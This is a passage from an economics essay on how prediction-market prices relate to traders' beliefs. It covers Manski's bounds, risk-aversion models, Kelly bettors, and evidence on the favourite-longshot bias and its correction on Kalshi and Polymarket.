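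Each dollar spent on "Yes" buys 1/π contracts, so a trader with belief *p* expects it to return *p*/π dollars, however many dollars she spends. If *p* is even slightly above the price π, she expects to get back more than she spends, so she puts her whole budget into "Yes". If *p* is below π, she puts it all into "No".

Suppose each trader has $1 and a share *S* of them have beliefs above the price. For every trader in the market, the optimists buy *S*/π "Yes" contracts and the pessimists buy (1 − *S*)/(1 − π) "No" contracts. The exchange issues the two kinds in pairs, so the quantities must match:

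*S*/π = (1 − *S*)/(1 − π), which gives *S* = π.

The price settles where it equals the share of traders who think the event's probability is higher than the price. For example, at a price of 0.70, 70% of traders think the event has more than a 70% chance of happening. Manski notes that Mukhtar Ali found the same condition in 1977 for bets on two-horse races.

For example, suppose ten traders have $100 each. Seven of them put the chance of the event at 80% and three put it at 20%. If "Yes" contracts trade at 70 cents and "No" contracts at 30 cents, the seven spend $700 on 1,000 "Yes" contracts and the three spend $300 on 1,000 "No" contracts, so the market balances. The mean belief is 62%, and no trader puts the chance at 70%.

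In this model, the price shows what share of traders have beliefs above or below it, but not how far their beliefs are from it. At a price of 0.70, the mean belief is lowest if 70% of traders have beliefs barely above the price and the other 30% think the event is impossible. The mean is then 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. It is highest if the 70% are certain of the event and the 30% have beliefs just below the price, which gives 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.91. For a price of π, the mean belief can be anywhere between π² and 2π − π².

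| Price | Lowest mean belief | Highest mean belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0975 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.9975 |

Manski concludes that prices near 0 or 1 are very informative about the mean belief. This is true if the uncertainty is measured in percentage points, but a price of 5 cents is consistent with a mean belief of 1 in 400 or of almost 1 in 10, and that difference could matter a great deal to someone insuring against the event.

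Manski's example is a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would be out of power by June 2003, which traded at 0.75 in October 2002. Under his assumptions, three quarters of the traders thought the chance was above 75%, but their mean belief could have been anywhere from 56% to 94%. The price also doesn't reveal how much they disagreed. Their beliefs could all have been close to 75%, or some traders could have been nearly certain that Hussein would fall and the rest nearly certain that he would not.

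If budgets differ, the price equals the share of the money held by traders who think the probability is higher than the price. Suppose the three pessimists have $300 each instead of $100. The optimists now hold $700 of the $1,600 in the market, and the price falls from 70 cents to about 44 cents, although nobody's beliefs have changed.

### Traders who hold some money back

Few people would bet everything they have on a small edge. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied to Manski in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* with a model in which traders dislike risk. Their main case is logarithmic utility, which corresponds to a relative risk aversion (γ) of 1.

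A trader with wealth *y* who buys *x* "Yes" contracts ends up with *y* + *x*(1 − π) if the event happens and *y* − *x*π if it doesn't. She chooses *x* to maximize

*p* ln(*y* + *x*(1 − π)) + (1 − *p*) ln(*y* − *x*π).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*p*(1 − π) / (*y* + *x*(1 − π)) = (1 − *p*)π / (*y* − *x*π),

and solving for *x* gives

*x* = *y*(*p* − π) / (π(1 − π)).

A negative *x* means that she buys "No". Her bet is proportional to her wealth and to the gap between her belief and the price, so a small edge leads to a small bet. The market balances when the values of *x* sum to zero across traders. This requires the sum of *y*(*p* − π) to be zero, and hence

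π = (sum of *y* × *p*) / (sum of *y*).

The price is the mean of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price is the ordinary mean.

With $100 each, the same ten traders now produce a price of 62 cents. Each optimist spends about $47 on 76 "Yes" contracts, and each pessimist spends about $68 on 178 "No" contracts. The pessimists bet more because their belief is 42 points from the price, while the optimists' is 18 points away. In Manski's model, this difference had no effect because every trader bet all their money. If the pessimists have $300 each, the price falls to about 46 cents.

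The weighted-report formula from the first section holds for each trader separately. After trading, an optimist has $129 if the event happens and $53 if it doesn't, so an extra dollar is worth only 0.41 times as much to her if it happens as if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds of her belief, 4, by 0.41 gives about 1.6, the odds of a 62% chance. Her exposure to the event comes entirely from her bets, and she stops betting when her weighted belief matches the price.

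Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, independently derived the same result for logarithmic utility. Manski (2005) acknowledged the result in a postscript to the final version of his paper, but added that the price in general depends on how traders' beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk are jointly distributed.

### Which way the price leans

*Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) proves that logarithmic utility is the only kind for which the price equals the mean belief whatever the beliefs are. The proof assumes that traders have the same wealth and attitude to risk. With any other utility function, the gap between the price and the mean belief depends on how beliefs are spread. The table gives prices for the ten traders above and for another ten, five of whom put the probability at 90% and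 five at 50%.

| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Seven at 80%, three at 20% (mean 62%) | Five at 90%, five at 50% (mean 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Manski's model) | 70 cents | 50 cents |
| 0.5 | 64 cents | 66 cents |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 62 cents | 70 cents |
| 2 | 62 cents | 72 cents |
| 5 | 63 cents | 74 cents |

In the right-hand market, beliefs are symmetric around their mean. Gjerstad proves that in such markets the price lies between the mean and 50 cents if γ is 0 or is between 0.5 and 1. If γ is above 1, the price is further from 50 cents than the mean is. His proof doesn't cover values between 0 and 0.5, but his numerical checks suggested that the price lies between the mean and 50 cents there too.

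He and Treich extend the result to other utility functions. They compare absolute risk aversion, −*u*″/*u*′, with absolute prudence, −*u*‴/*u*″, which measures how strongly risk affects a person's decisions. With symmetric beliefs, the price always leans toward 50 cents if prudence is more than twice risk aversion, and away from 50 cents if it is less. For the utility functions in the table, a person with wealth *W* has risk aversion γ/*W* and prudence (γ + 1)/*W*, so the dividing line is γ = 1.

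Prices lean toward 50 cents partly because traders have limited budgets. If "Yes" costs 10 cents, $100 buys 1,000 "Yes" contracts but only 111 "No" contracts. Bold traders who think the event is less than 10% likely soon run out of money, so the price stays too high. This is one possible explanation of the favourite-longshot bias. When traders are very cautious, they bet little unless the price is far from their belief, so those with extreme beliefs have the most influence and pull the price toward 0 or 100 cents instead.

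These results on direction depend on symmetry. In the left-hand market, where beliefs are skewed, a γ of 0.5 moves the price away from 50 cents. He and Treich give a similar case, also with a γ of 0.5, in which three quarters of traders put the probability at 10% and the rest put it at 90%. The price is 27.2 cents, below the mean belief of 30%. An analyst who knows traders' risk aversion therefore also needs to know how their beliefs are distributed to tell which way to correct the price.

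A price can differ even from a belief that every trader shares. He and Treich show this for a market with three outcomes and constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that a trader's willingness to take a given bet doesn't depend on her wealth. An earlier version of their paper, *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy* (2012), shows that each price is then proportional to the geometric mean of traders' beliefs. Suppose two traders both give candidate A a 40% chance. One gives B 10% and C 50%, and the other gives B 50% and C 10%. The geometric mean is 0.40 for A, but √(0.10 × 0.50), or about 0.22, for both B and C. After rescaling so that the prices sum to $1, A costs 47 cents, although both traders put its chance at 40%. If the exchange offered only a contract on A and one against A, the price of A would be 40 cents.

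### How large the gap is likely to be

Manski wrote that his assumptions might be a best case for inferring beliefs from prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz called them a worst case, and their numerical results support that view. They drew beliefs evenly from a range 10 percentage points wide and calculated prices for several degrees of risk aversion. The price was typically within one percentage point of the mean belief, though the gap was larger under risk neutrality. Doubling the range of beliefs widened the gaps, but they remained small for ordinary degrees of risk aversion. The gaps were largest for prices near $0 and $1 and generally very small between 20 and 80 cents.

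Gjerstad obtained similar results with beliefs that cluster around a central value. For values of γ between 0.68 and 0.97, a range from an earlier study of investors, the price was within 0.8 cents of the mean in all five symmetric distributions he tried. He argues that such distributions are more realistic than those in Manski's extreme cases, where, for example, some traders are certain of the event and all the others hold beliefs just below the price. His argument makes wide gaps between the price and the mean belief seem less likely, but the price alone cannot rule them out.

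Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried to estimate how dispersed beliefs are. On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of people thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. They fitted distributions of belief to both figures, assuming three possible shapes and seven attitudes to risk. The implied mean belief ranged from 54.2% to 58.6%, and it differed most from the price when traders were assumed to be risk-neutral. These estimates assume that traders held the same beliefs as the public. The price was also near 50 cents, where the gap between price and mean belief tends to be small unless traders are sharply divided.

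Wolfers and Zitzewitz got direct data on beliefs from a football contest. For each game, about 1,320 players stated a probability of victory and received a score under a quadratic rule that rewarded honesty. The researchers excluded the 40% or so of players who often answered 0 or 1. The other players' average answer was close to the price on a betting exchange, but the price was usually somewhat more extreme. A γ of about 5 fitted best. The players may also have known less than the people betting money, which would keep the players' average closer to 50%.

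Wolfers and Zitzewitz also used a survey that asked Americans for the chance that a share fund would rise by at least 10% in a year. The answers averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The researchers compared the answers with a price estimated from share options and found that a γ of 1 or 2 best reconciled the two. But their model assumes that traders' wealth depends on the event only through their bets. Most shareholders are richer when the market rises, so the option price also includes a risk premium, and the estimate of γ partly reflects this premium. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that neither comparison is a robust way to measure risk aversion.

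### Outside stakes and unequal wealth

Outside stakes are easy to add to the logarithmic model. If every trader has wealth *w* and will gain a further sum *D* if the event happens, He and Treich show that the price is

π = *wm* / (*w* + *D*(1 − *m*)),

where *m* is the mean belief. With a mean belief of 5% and a loss of 20% of wealth, *D* is −0.2*w* and the price is 6.2 cents, the same as in the earlier crash table for a γ of 1. If traders' stakes average zero and are unrelated to their beliefs, as may be roughly true in an election, the price is again the mean belief.

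The assumption that wealth is unrelated to belief is harder to defend, since a few traders often account for most of the money. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied anonymized trades that Kalshi provided from its 2024 election markets. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume. Those with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79%, and 64% of their volume in the main contract was on Donald Trump. People who traded only once put 73% of their volume on Kamala Harris. An active trader can use the same money many times, so volume doesn't measure wealth, but the price must have depended far more on a small group of heavy traders than on the typical participant. In Crane and Strumpf's model, the price is the mean belief weighted by dollars.

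Differences in risk aversion also give some traders more influence on the price than others. In one of He and Treich's examples, two traders have beliefs of 10% and 90%, so the mean is 50%. If the optimist is three times as risk-averse as the pessimist, the price is 25 cents. If the pessimist is three times as risk-averse, it is 75 cents. An observer who saw only the price could easily think the traders' beliefs had changed, when only their risk aversion had.

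Weighting by wealth might improve a forecast if the richest traders became rich by forecasting well. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock show how this can happen in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*. Kelly bettors stake the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run, which also maximizes expected logarithmic utility. If a Kelly bettor believes an event has probability *p* and the price is π, her wealth is multiplied by *p*/π if the event happens and by (1 − *p*)/(1 − π) if it does not. If we treat each trader's initial share of the wealth as the prior probability that she is right, Bayes' rule updates that probability by the same factors.

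If the event happens in the market of ten traders with $100 each, each optimist's wealth rises to $129 and each pessimist's falls to $32. If they then bet on a similar, independent event with the same beliefs, the price is 74 cents instead of 62. If the first event doesn't happen, the next price is 42 cents. In Manski's model, the first result would bankrupt everyone who bet on the losing side.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that such a market can't do much worse than its best trader. Under the logarithmic score, the market's total penalty over any series of events exceeds that trader's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the trader's initial share of the wealth. For a trader who starts with 1% of the money, the limit is 4.6, which over 1,000 events averages less than 0.005 per event. The guarantee requires the same Kelly bettors to take part throughout, with no new money arriving.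 An election market that attracts new customers every day meets neither condition.

### Learning from the price

The models so far also assume that traders don't treat the price as evidence. Manski shows that his result still holds with some learning. If each trader moves part of the way from her original belief toward the price, everyone who started above it is still above it, so the price doesn't change. For example, if the ten traders each move halfway toward 70%, the optimists' belief becomes 75% and the pessimists' becomes 45%. The price remains 70 cents, but the mean belief rises from 62% to 66%, which narrows the gap between them.

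Beygelzimer and colleagues show that, among Kelly bettors, partial learning is the same as betting a fixed fraction λ of the usual stake. The price becomes a mean of their beliefs weighted by λ times wealth, so traders who trust their own judgement have more influence. If our three pessimists move halfway toward the price while the seven optimists ignore it, the price rises from 62 to 69 cents. An outsider would see stronger confidence in the event, although no one has received new information about it.

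A fully rational trader might go further and adopt the price as her own belief, because it reflects more information than she has. If everyone did so, nobody would have a reason to trade. *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009) avoids this problem by assuming that people have different prior beliefs. Its traders are risk-neutral, have limited budgets, and learn what they can from the price. The price then reacts too little to news, and reacts less when prior beliefs differ more. The condition *S* = π helps to explain why. For the price to rise from 70 to 80 cents, the share of traders whose beliefs are above it must rise from 70% to 80%. The trader whose belief equals the price then has a more pessimistic prior than the one before, so the price rises by less than any given trader's belief.

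### Forecasting well without a mean belief

In the 2004 Marginal Revolution post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean*, the economist Alex Tabarrok accepted Manski's point that the price is not the traders' mean belief but asked, "who said it was?" He objected that supporters of prediction markets make a different claim, that the price is a good predictor of the event, perhaps the best available. To challenge that claim, Manski would have had to show that some other way of combining people's information predicts better, and he had not tried to.

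Manski quotes an earlier paper in which Wolfers, Zitzewitz and Andrew Leigh argued that markets "aggregate opinions" and give people a reason to reveal their true beliefs. But Tabarrok is right that a price's accuracy is a separate question from whether it measures beliefs. If one well-informed trader has nearly all the money, the market price could forecast very well yet differ greatly from the average trader's belief. A price could also match the mean belief exactly and forecast badly because most traders were wrong. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a price measures what people believe, and Manski's bounds are no evidence that it forecasts badly.

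*Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov, 2017) describes a tournament whose organizers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in prediction markets or to state probabilities in polls. Across 261 geopolitical events, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polled forecasts. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the traders were better forecasters to begin with. We can't tell from this result whether the market combined beliefs better than an average would, or whether trading led people to form better beliefs.

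Crane and Strumpf found that markets also did well in the 2024 presidential race. Kalshi and three other markets without tight betting limits had average daily Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, compared with 0.241 to 0.252 for three poll-based forecasting models. PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219. Such a limit reduces the influence of wealthy traders, so if their money improves the forecast, we would expect PredictIt to do worse. But all these scores are for a single outcome. Someone who gave Trump a 58% chance every day, regardless of the news, would have scored 0.176. In 24 contracts on House races, which opened six days before the election and attracted little money, one of the poll-based models scored 0.192 and Kalshi scored 0.241.

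Other studies have found the kind of alternative Tabarrok said was missing. Erikson and Wlezien (2008) compared polls with prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university-run exchange, for presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They argue that a poll lead measures opinion on the day, so it needs discounting before being compared with a forecast of the result. After that adjustment, the polls predicted the results better than the prices did. Traders had generally expected more change during the campaign than the polls justified.

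The geopolitical tournament also produced such an alternative. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the most accurate forecasts came from teams of up to 15 people, whose stated probabilities the researchers combined with an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records. Kelly betting also gives successful forecasters more weight, by making them wealthier, but the algorithm can do so without anyone having to win or lose money first. In Overcoming Bias' *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson summarizes a later comparison across 147 questions. It found that markets run by an automated trader did about as well as this more complex kind of polling, which beat simpler polls.

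## The favourite-longshot bias and its competing explanations

Gamblers tend to pay too much for bets on unlikely outcomes and too little for bets on likely ones, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Disagreement among traders with limited budgets could cause it, as explained in the previous section, but so could a taste for risk, misjudged probabilities, fear of better-informed traders, or fees. How well a price reflects belief depends on the cause. If bettors enjoy risk, they pay more for a long shot than their own estimate of its probability justifies. If they misjudge small chances, the price may match their mistaken belief.

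### Measuring the bias

We measure the bias by grouping past bets by price and comparing each group's price with the share of its bets that won. If contracts that pay $1 cost *P* dollars each and a share *w* of them win, the average return is *w*/*P* − 1. In an example from *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), 5-cent contracts that win 3% of the time lose 40% on average, while 95-cent contracts that win 98% of the time gain about 3%. The prices are wrong by 2 and 3 percentage points, but the error affects the return on the 5-cent contract far more because it is a much larger share of the price.

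The first evidence came from American racetracks, where the holders of winning tickets share all the money bet on a race after the track takes a cut. A horse's odds therefore depend only on its share of the money. *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (Griffith, 1949) grouped the horses in 1,386 races by their odds. If a winning $1 ticket returns $5 after adjusting for the track's cut, about 20 of every 100 such horses should win. Favourites won more often than their odds implied and long shots less often, with the crossover at a probability of about 0.16.

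He interpreted the odds as a "psychological probability" and thought bettors' wealth might affect it. But when he repeated the calculation for August 1934, during the Depression, the crossover was almost the same, at 0.18. Ali's *Probability and Utility Estimates for Racetrack Bettors* (2008, first published in 1977) found the same bias in 20,247 harness races.

The largest racetrack study is Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, which uses all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Bets on horses at 100 to 1 or longer lost 61% on average, bets on horses picked at random lost 23%, and bets on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%. Snowberg and Wolfers found similar patterns in Australia and Britain, and they mention only a few exceptions, from studies of Hong Kong and Japan.

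### Makers and takers on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues looked for the bias on Kalshi, using trades from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. For each of 46,282 contracts, they recorded the final price and, where available, the price at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Every trade has a "Yes" buyer and a "No" buyer, and counting the price each paid gave them 313,972 prices. About two thirds were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

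Contracts with higher prices won more often, and prices became more accurate as closing approached. But buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. Losses shrank as prices rose, and buyers of contracts above 50 cents made small gains. The bias appeared at every level of trading volume, and it was no weaker where the average trade was larger.

Although one trader's loss is another's gain, the average return before fees was −20% because the average gives every contract equal weight. If a 5-cent "Yes" loses, its buyer loses 100% and the buyer of the 95-cent "No" gains only 5.3%, so the two returns average about −47% even though no money has left the market.

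Kalshi's records also distinguish the maker, who posts an offer, from the taker, who accepts it. For example, if the cheapest "Yes" on offer costs 32 cents, a taker can buy it immediately, while a maker can offer to pay 30 cents and risk that nobody accepts. Makers had an average return of −9.64%, compared with −31.46% for takers, who also paid all the fees in this period. Takers bought more of the cheapest contracts, but makers lost money on those too. On contracts costing 50 cents or more, makers earned 2.6%.

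### Too many bets on "Yes"

In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) found a different error in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. They compared "single-name" markets, on one person or company, with "broad-based" markets, on topics like inflation or share indices. In single-name markets, takers bought "Yes" in 60.9% of contracts, but "Yes" won in only 32.5%.

For each market, Bartlett and O'Hara averaged the "Yes" prices over the first 80% of its trading life, before the outcome became obvious. Single-name prices were 4.5 percentage points too high on average, compared with 0.2 points for broad-based markets. "Yes" contracts priced in the forties won only 37% of the time, 8.6 points below the probability implied by their prices.

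In single-name markets, "Yes" was too expensive in every price range, whereas under the favourite-longshot bias a 90-cent "Yes" should be too cheap. Overpricing across the whole range is closer to the effect of a constant weight ratio above one, which raises every reported probability. For the contracts priced in the forties, the ratio would be about 1.4. But fitting a formula to the prices doesn't establish the cause, and Bartlett and O'Hara attribute the error to optimism rather than to anything takers had at stake in the events.

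### Taste for risk or misjudged chances

A taste for risk would explain why gamblers accept such poor returns on long shots. If each additional dollar is worth more to a bettor than the last, her utility function is convex, and she will accept a lower average return for a chance at a larger prize. *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (2012) notes that Martin Weitzman, in 1965, and Ali estimated convex utility functions from racetrack odds.

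Snowberg and Wolfers's figures show how convex the function must be. Bettors lost about 18% of their stakes on horses at 9 to 1, so those horses won about 8.2% of the time. If bettors lose 61% on a 100-to-1 horse, it wins about 0.39% of the time. For a bettor to be indifferent between the two bets, she must value the larger prize about 21 times as much as the smaller one, although it is only ten times as large.

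The same odds fit a bettor who doesn't care about risk but treats a 0.39% chance as if it were about 1%. In psychology experiments, people distinguish poorly between small and tiny probabilities. Both explanations can fit the odds on single winners exactly, so the identification problem arises here too.

Snowberg and Wolfers used compound bets to distinguish the risk-love explanation from the misperception explanation. One such bet is the exacta, a bet on which horse will finish first and which second. In the risk-love model, bettors know the true chance of the combination and price it like any other bet with that chance. In the misperception model, they misjudge the chance that one horse wins, separately misjudge the chance that the other then comes second, and multiply the two.

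A 4-to-1 horse and a 9-to-1 horse have implied chances of winning of 0.20 and 0.10. If the 4-to-1 horse wins, the 9-to-1 horse's implied chance of coming second is 0.10/(1 − 0.20) = 0.125. The misperception model therefore gives the exacta, a bet on the first two finishers in order, an implied chance of 0.20 × 0.125 = 0.025, or odds of 39 to 1. For the reverse order, it gives odds of 44 to 1. Both figures match the average odds at the track.

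They ran the same comparison for quinellas (bets on the first two horses in either order) and trifectas (bets on the first three in order).

| Type of bet | Average error, risk-love model | Average error, misperception model | Share of bets where misperception was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

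A second test compared exactas with quinellas on the same two horses. For the pair above, the quinella paid about 20 to 1, so a $1 ticket returns $21 whichever horse wins, while the exacta returns $40 but only if the favourite comes first. If bettors were risk-neutral and correctly informed, those payouts would imply a 21/40, or 52.5%, chance that the favourite beats the other horse. A risk-lover values $40 at more than twice $21, so the risk-love model implies a chance below 50%. It also implies a chance below 50% for the reverse order, and the two can't both be true. Across 60,288 races, the risk-love model's predictions of which horse would come first were negatively correlated with the results, while the misperception model's were positively correlated.

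These results favour misperception, but the model's remaining errors are large. The model also assumes that bettors judge each stage separately. If they misjudged the combined chance in one step, it would make the same predictions as risk-love. Snowberg and Wolfers also point out that "misperception" could be a preference. A bettor might know that a horse has a 1% chance of winning and still give that chance extra weight when betting. In that case, the price would not reflect her belief, which is correct.

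Compound bets on Kalshi fit the misperception model less well. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied parlays, which pay only if several teams all win their separate games. They cost more than the product of the individual prices, even when those prices were well calibrated. The misperception model predicts a price equal to the product, so something else must raise it. Moshrefi attributes the difference to a markup on the parlay.

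### Disagreement, insiders and fees

Bürgi and colleagues tested whether disagreement alone could produce Kalshi's pattern. In their model, each trader buys one standard-sized contract, and beliefs vary around the true probability. Traders with extreme beliefs become takers because they don't want to risk missing a trade, while those with more moderate beliefs become makers. If beliefs are correct on average, makers profit at the takers' expense and earn their largest percentage profits on cheap contracts, but makers on Kalshi lost most on those contracts.

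The model fits only if average beliefs also lean toward 50%. In the version Bürgi and colleagues prefer, the average belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. They describe this bias as modest, but it turns a true 5% chance into an average belief of about 9%. They didn't test whether a taste for long shots would fit equally well. Snowberg and Wolfers's argument suggests it might, because these are simple bets.

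Hyun Song Shin proposed in the early 1990s that the bias could come from sellers protecting themselves against insiders. In his model, as Bartlett and O'Hara summarize it, a monopolist bookmaker offers worse odds because some customers already know the result. A simplified example shows why this affects long shots most. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, and 2 of a bookmaker's 100 customers are insiders who always buy the winning side. The other 98 split their bets in line with the true probabilities, so on average 4.9 of them buy "Yes".

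If the event happens, the bookmaker has sold 6.9 "Yes" contracts and pays out on all of them. If it doesn't, the bookmaker has sold only 4.9. Expected sales are 5 contracts and the expected payout is 0.05 × $6.90 = $0.345, so the break-even price is 6.9 cents. The same calculation for "No" gives 95.1 cents. Although nobody has misjudged anything, ordinary buyers lose about 28% on the long shot and only 0.1% on the favourite.

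Shin's explanation predicts no bias without insiders. It also predicts that sellers raise prices to cover their losses to insiders, which they can do only with market power. Makers on Kalshi compete with one another, yet they earned 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets, where insiders are most active, and 0.82 cents in broad-based ones.

Bartlett and O'Hara conclude that money from optimistic buyers covers what makers lose to insiders. Their example is a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. Members of a student fraternity reportedly learned of his family's plans and bought "No". He didn't attend, but makers still earned $29,274, because other takers had bought 518,000 "Yes" contracts.

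Fees also add proportionally more to the cost of cheap contracts. Kalshi charged takers 7 × *P*(1 − *P*) cents per contract, with *P* in dollars, before rounding. The fee is 0.33 cents at a price of 5 or 95 cents, which adds 6.7% to the cost of the long shot but only 0.35% to that of the favourite. Fees can't be the whole explanation, because the bias appears even before fees are deducted, and makers, who paid no fees, lost money on cheap contracts. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) likewise found losses on long shots in Polymarket contracts without reported fees.

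Minimum price steps matter only for the lowest-priced contracts. Kalshi's prices are whole cents from 1 to 99, so a buyer betting on an event with a 0.2% chance has to pay at least 1 cent and loses 80% on average. The one-cent minimum can't explain why takers also typically lost money on contracts costing between 11 and 20 cents. The wait for payment, discussed earlier, also has too small an effect to explain the bias in Bürgi and colleagues' data, since all the prices come from the last ten days before closing.

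Whatever causes the bias, traders should be able to profit by selling overpriced contracts until the error disappears. Bartlett and O'Hara calculated that selling "Yes" to every taker who wanted it in single-name markets, and never buying it, would have earned $9.91 million, compared with $4.58 million for makers' trades on both sides. But the strategy's results varied more than three times as much from market to market, and "Yes" won in every market in its worst-performing fifth. The seller's exposure to insiders therefore helps the bias persist, even if optimism or misperception created it.

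### Correcting a 5-cent contract

Only some of these explanations involve what the reporter stands to gain or lose. A risk-lover's price departs from her belief because of what she could win, and Shin's bookmaker raises prices because of what he could lose to insiders. Bettors who misjudge the chances have mistaken beliefs, and fees and price steps come from the exchange's rules. Any of these explanations can make a 5-cent price a poor estimate of a probability.

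We can correct the price without knowing the cause by using a calibration curve, which shows how often past contracts won at each price. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to 156,986 "Yes" prices:

average profit in cents = −1.736 + 0.034 × price in cents.

A buyer of a 5-cent contract can expect to lose 1.57 cents before fees (−1.736 + 0.170 = −1.57), or 31% of the price. The contract is worth about 3.4 cents on average, so the corrected probability is 3.4%. For a 95-cent contract, the corrected probability is 96.5%.

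The straight line fails for the cheapest contracts, since it gives a 1-cent contract a probability of −0.7%. One of the formulas Moshrefi uses avoids this by working in odds:

corrected odds = (odds implied by the price)ᵏ,

where *k* is 1 if prices need no correction. Setting *k* to 1.133 also turns 5% into 3.4%, but it turns 1% into 0.5%. Multiplying the odds by a constant weight ratio would not work here, because that moves every probability in the same direction, and long shots need to come down while favourites go up.

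The corrected figure estimates how often such events happen, which may differ from what traders believe. If traders like risk but judge chances accurately, they also believe the chance is 3.4%. If they misjudge small chances, they may believe it is close to 5%, and the correction has replaced their belief with a better estimate.

### Where the correction fails

The right correction depends on which past contracts we use. Bürgi and colleagues also fitted lines to different groups of Kalshi contracts, which give these corrected probabilities:

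| Contracts used for the fit | "Yes" at 5 cents | "Yes" at 95 cents |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.4% | 96.5% |
| Events with a single contract | 4.6% | 98.7% |
| Events where only one contract can win | 3.3% | 94.9% |
| Climate and weather | 4.2% | 96.9% |
| Entertainment | 2.3% | 94.1% |
| All, 2025 only | 3.3% | 95.1% |

Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence that the bias was weakening in 2025, because the fitted line was less steep. In the table, however, the improvement was among high-priced contracts, and a 5-cent "Yes" was still about as overpriced as before. On the 2025 line, "Yes" is overpriced at every price up to 88 cents, which looks more like Bartlett and O'Hara's excess of "Yes" bets than the traditional bias, though the slope for that year is imprecise.

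A correction estimated from Kalshi data may have the wrong sign on another exchange. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe studied 588 million trades on Polymarket. Contracts bought for less than 10 cents lost 6.3% on average when every contract counts equally, but gained 4.1% when related contracts are grouped by event and every event counts equally. Pooling all the money spent gives a loss of 19.3%, though the confidence interval runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain.

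Results on Polymarket also differed by category. Long shots in politics and cryptocurrency lost money by both of the study's main measures. Sports long shots gained 2.4% with contracts counted equally and 18% with the money pooled, but neither gain was statistically significant. Weather long shots lost 25% with contracts counted equally and gained 25% with the money pooled. Moshrefi notes that earlier studies of betting on baseball and ice hockey found a reversed bias, with long shots underpriced. Applying the Kalshi correction to those markets would make prices less accurate.

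Even the sign of the error can depend on how we measure it. When Polymarket contracts are counted equally, those priced under 10 cents paid out 0.24 cents more than they cost on average, but their average return was −6.3%. The losses were concentrated in the lower-priced contracts, where a fraction of a cent is a large share of the price. An analyst who wants to correct a probability should therefore use win rates at each price, because a correction based on the average return over a range of prices can have the wrong sign.

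In thinly traded markets, it may not be clear which price to correct. In one Kalshi inflation market, "Yes" cost 32 cents to buy, but a seller would have received only 28 cents, which was also the last traded price. For a contract near 5 cents, a 4-cent gap would be more than twice the correction. Bürgi and colleagues excluded contracts with less than $1,000 of trading or very wide gaps, so their curve provides little evidence about such markets.

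A new exchange may also have too few past contracts to estimate its own curve. Distinguishing a 3.4% win rate from a 5% one with reasonable confidence takes nearly 800 independent contracts. Contracts on the same event aren't independent, since one result can settle them all.

The correction can also change during a contract's life. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) suggests that this happens because the balance between private information and noise shifts as news arrives. In 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey, Moshrefi found that prices were well calibrated through most of each game. But in the last ten minutes before the market closed, hockey contracts costing between 10 and 40 cents almost never won.

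Moshrefi suggests that traders on the losing side were paying extra to insure themselves, but says the data can't rule out other causes. Part of the effect may come from measuring time back from the market's close, which happens when the game ends. If a hockey team equalizes late, the game goes into overtime, and trades made just before that goal fall outside the last ten minutes. The remaining sample therefore contains too many games in which the trailing team never recovered. A trader watching the game can't tell whether the trailing team will equalize, so she can't correct for this while the contract is still trading.

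## Probabilities stated by people who can be blamed

Weather presenters, intelligence analysts and seismologists are exposed to how other people react to their forecasts, though they usually have no money at stake in the events. If a weather presenter gives rain a 10% chance and it pours, viewers complain, but a dry day after a 40% forecast annoys hardly anyone. Presenters therefore have a reason to state a higher chance of rain than they believe.

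### Which way blame pushes a number

The best report is higher than the reporter's belief when people punish a missed event more than a false alarm, which makes the weight ratio greater than one, and lower when they punish the false alarm more.

Some forecasters get blamed for any confident error, whichever way it goes. To model this, suppose critics react so strongly to large errors that the penalty is the cube of the error instead of its square. With belief *p* and report *r*, the reporter expects to pay

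*p*(1 − *r*)³ + (1 − *p*)*r*³,
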